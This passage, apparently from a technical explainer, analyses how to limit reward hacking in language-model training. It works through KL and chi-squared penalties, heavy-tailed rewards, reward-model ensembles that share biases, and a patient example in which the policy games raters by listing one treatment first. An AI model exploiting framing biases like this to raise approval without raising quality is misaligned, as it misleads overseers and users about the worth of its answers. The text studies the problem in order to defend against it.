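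Developers can test the restating model on counterfactual pairs of answers. If two answers differ only in framing, their restatements should be the same, apart from any random ordering. If they differ in a side effect, their restatements should differ too. Developers would still have to train a policy on restated answers to learn what it exploits next.

### Limiting optimisation

The KL penalty limits how strongly the policy is optimized for approval of any kind, including approval gained through framings that nobody has listed. If a feature is normally distributed in the reference policy's answers, a KL divergence of $d$ nats (the unit when KL is computed with natural logarithms) allows the feature's average to shift by at most $\sqrt{2d}$ standard deviations. For example, 0.5 nats allow a shift of up to one standard deviation, and 2 nats allow up to two.

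A limit on KL divergence also restricts how much quality can improve, and making an already common framing universal takes little divergence. A policy that lists A first in half of its answers can switch to doing so every time with a divergence of 0.69 nats, whereas raising quality by 2 standard deviations requires 2 nats. A KL budget large enough for much better advice is therefore also large enough for this exploit.

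The limit on average scores fails if scores are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an extreme score falls more slowly than any exponential. Suppose the chance of a score above $t$ is $1/t^2$. One reference answer in a million scores above 1,000, and those answers average 2,000. A policy that gives such answers 1% of the time gains about 20 points on average, with a KL divergence of only 0.08 nats from the reference policy. Answers that score above 100,000 average 200,000. A policy that gives those once in 10,000 times also gains about 20 points, with a divergence of only 0.001 nats. Almost all of its answers stay the same, so their average quality hardly changes.

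Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that when the reward is heavy-tailed, a policy can reach any average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original model. They also prove that quality can rise without limit as developers relax the KL penalty, provided that reward errors and true quality are independent and light-tailed and that quality has no upper limit. They note that errors and quality don't seem to be independent in practice.

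Their tests of two reward models mostly suggested light tails. They also searched one model for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the best one 1% of the time would have added more than 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the reward by about 0.02 points. This failure can't happen when the reward is bounded, as it is with human ratings from 0 to 10. For such ratings, common framings that add little KL divergence are the more pressing concern.

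Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose penalising a different measure of distance, the chi-squared divergence:

$$\chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} - 1\right]$$

The χ² divergence penalises a move toward rare answers much more heavily than the KL divergence does. If a policy switches to always listing A first, the χ² divergence is 1 when the reference policy listed A first half the time and 999 when it did so once in 1,000 answers. The corresponding KL divergences are 0.69 and 6.9.

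This measure comes with a lower bound on the change in true quality. Let $\Delta Q$ and $\Delta A$ be the changes in average quality and approval, $\sigma_Q$ and $\sigma_A$ their standard deviations over the reference policy's answers, and $r$ the correlation between them on those answers. Provided that $r$ is positive,

$$\frac{\Delta Q}{\sigma_Q} \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\Delta A}{\sigma_A} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

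The correlation reflects every way in which approval departs from quality, so developers don't have to identify the framings responsible. They do need trustworthy quality ratings for a sample of the reference policy's answers. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) restates the suggested penalty weight, $\sigma_A\sqrt{1-r^2}$, which multiplies the square root of the divergence. The penalty is heavier when approval tracks quality less closely.

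The bound can be very conservative. In the Gaussian model after a perfect screen, filtered approval is the sum of quality and one untested framing that is uncorrelated with it, so $r$ is 0.71. If light training raises both quality and the framing by half a standard deviation, the bound guarantees a rise in quality of only 0.19. Once both have risen by about 0.8, the bound no longer guarantees any improvement, although quality continues to improve.

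In Laidlaw and colleagues' language-model experiment, a larger reward model stood in for true quality and a smaller one supplied the training reward. The true score was 16.37 before training and 9.16 after training without a penalty. It reached 16.81 with the best KL penalty and 16.94 with the best chi-squared penalty. The gap between the two penalties is smaller than the standard deviation across the KL runs (0.27), so most of the benefit came from having a penalty at all. The weight for each penalty was also chosen using the true score, which developers usually can't observe.

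### Using several reward models

An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models and uses, for example, their average or lowest score. An ensemble helps when the models make different mistakes. If only one of three models favours triple spaces, taking the lowest score removes most or all of the incentive to use them.

Taking the lowest score from several models does not remove a bias they all share. Suppose three models each give an answer 7 points when B comes first, but 7.9, 7.7 and 7.5 when A does. The lowest score is still half a point higher when A comes first. A shared bias like this is likely if people favour that order, because every model that predicts people well will learn their preference.

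Reward models can share a bias even after correction. When Lamparth and colleagues applied a published length correction to five reward models, all five still favoured longer answers to the same mathematics problem. Averaging their scores would leave that preference in place. Eisenstein and co-authors state in the title of their 2024 study, which Yang and colleagues cite, that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Baldo and colleagues also doubt that any combination of reward models can stay free of exploits on its own.

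### The two treatments again

In the patient example, the screen might cover length, flattery and confidence but not order. Putting the recommended treatment first would then still earn 0.9 points, and training at $\beta = 0.5$ would still raise the share of answers that do so from 50% to 86%.

Neither varying the three listed tests at random nor using an ensemble whose members all share the raters' preference would change that. A heavier KL penalty would, but holding the share to 60% requires raising $\beta$ to about 2.2, which in the Gaussian model cuts the gain in quality from 2 standard deviations to 0.45.

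Restating the answers with the treatments in random order is more promising because the policy could no longer gain from the order it chose. Raters would still need a separate check for side effects that the answers left out.

The developers should also compare the trained policy's answers with those of the reference policy, and then with those of a second reference policy. If they count which treatment comes first, a change from 50% to 86% will be obvious in a few hundred answers. If nobody thinks to count it, a classifier trained to tell the two sets of answers apart might still detect the change. It would also detect genuine improvements, so someone would have to work out which differences were only in framing. Laidlaw and colleagues use a similar classifier to measure how far policies have moved in non-language tasks.

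Once the developers find the effect of order, they can add order to the screen. If they had been holding order out, they would then need to hold out another dimension, such as which treatment the answer presents as the default.
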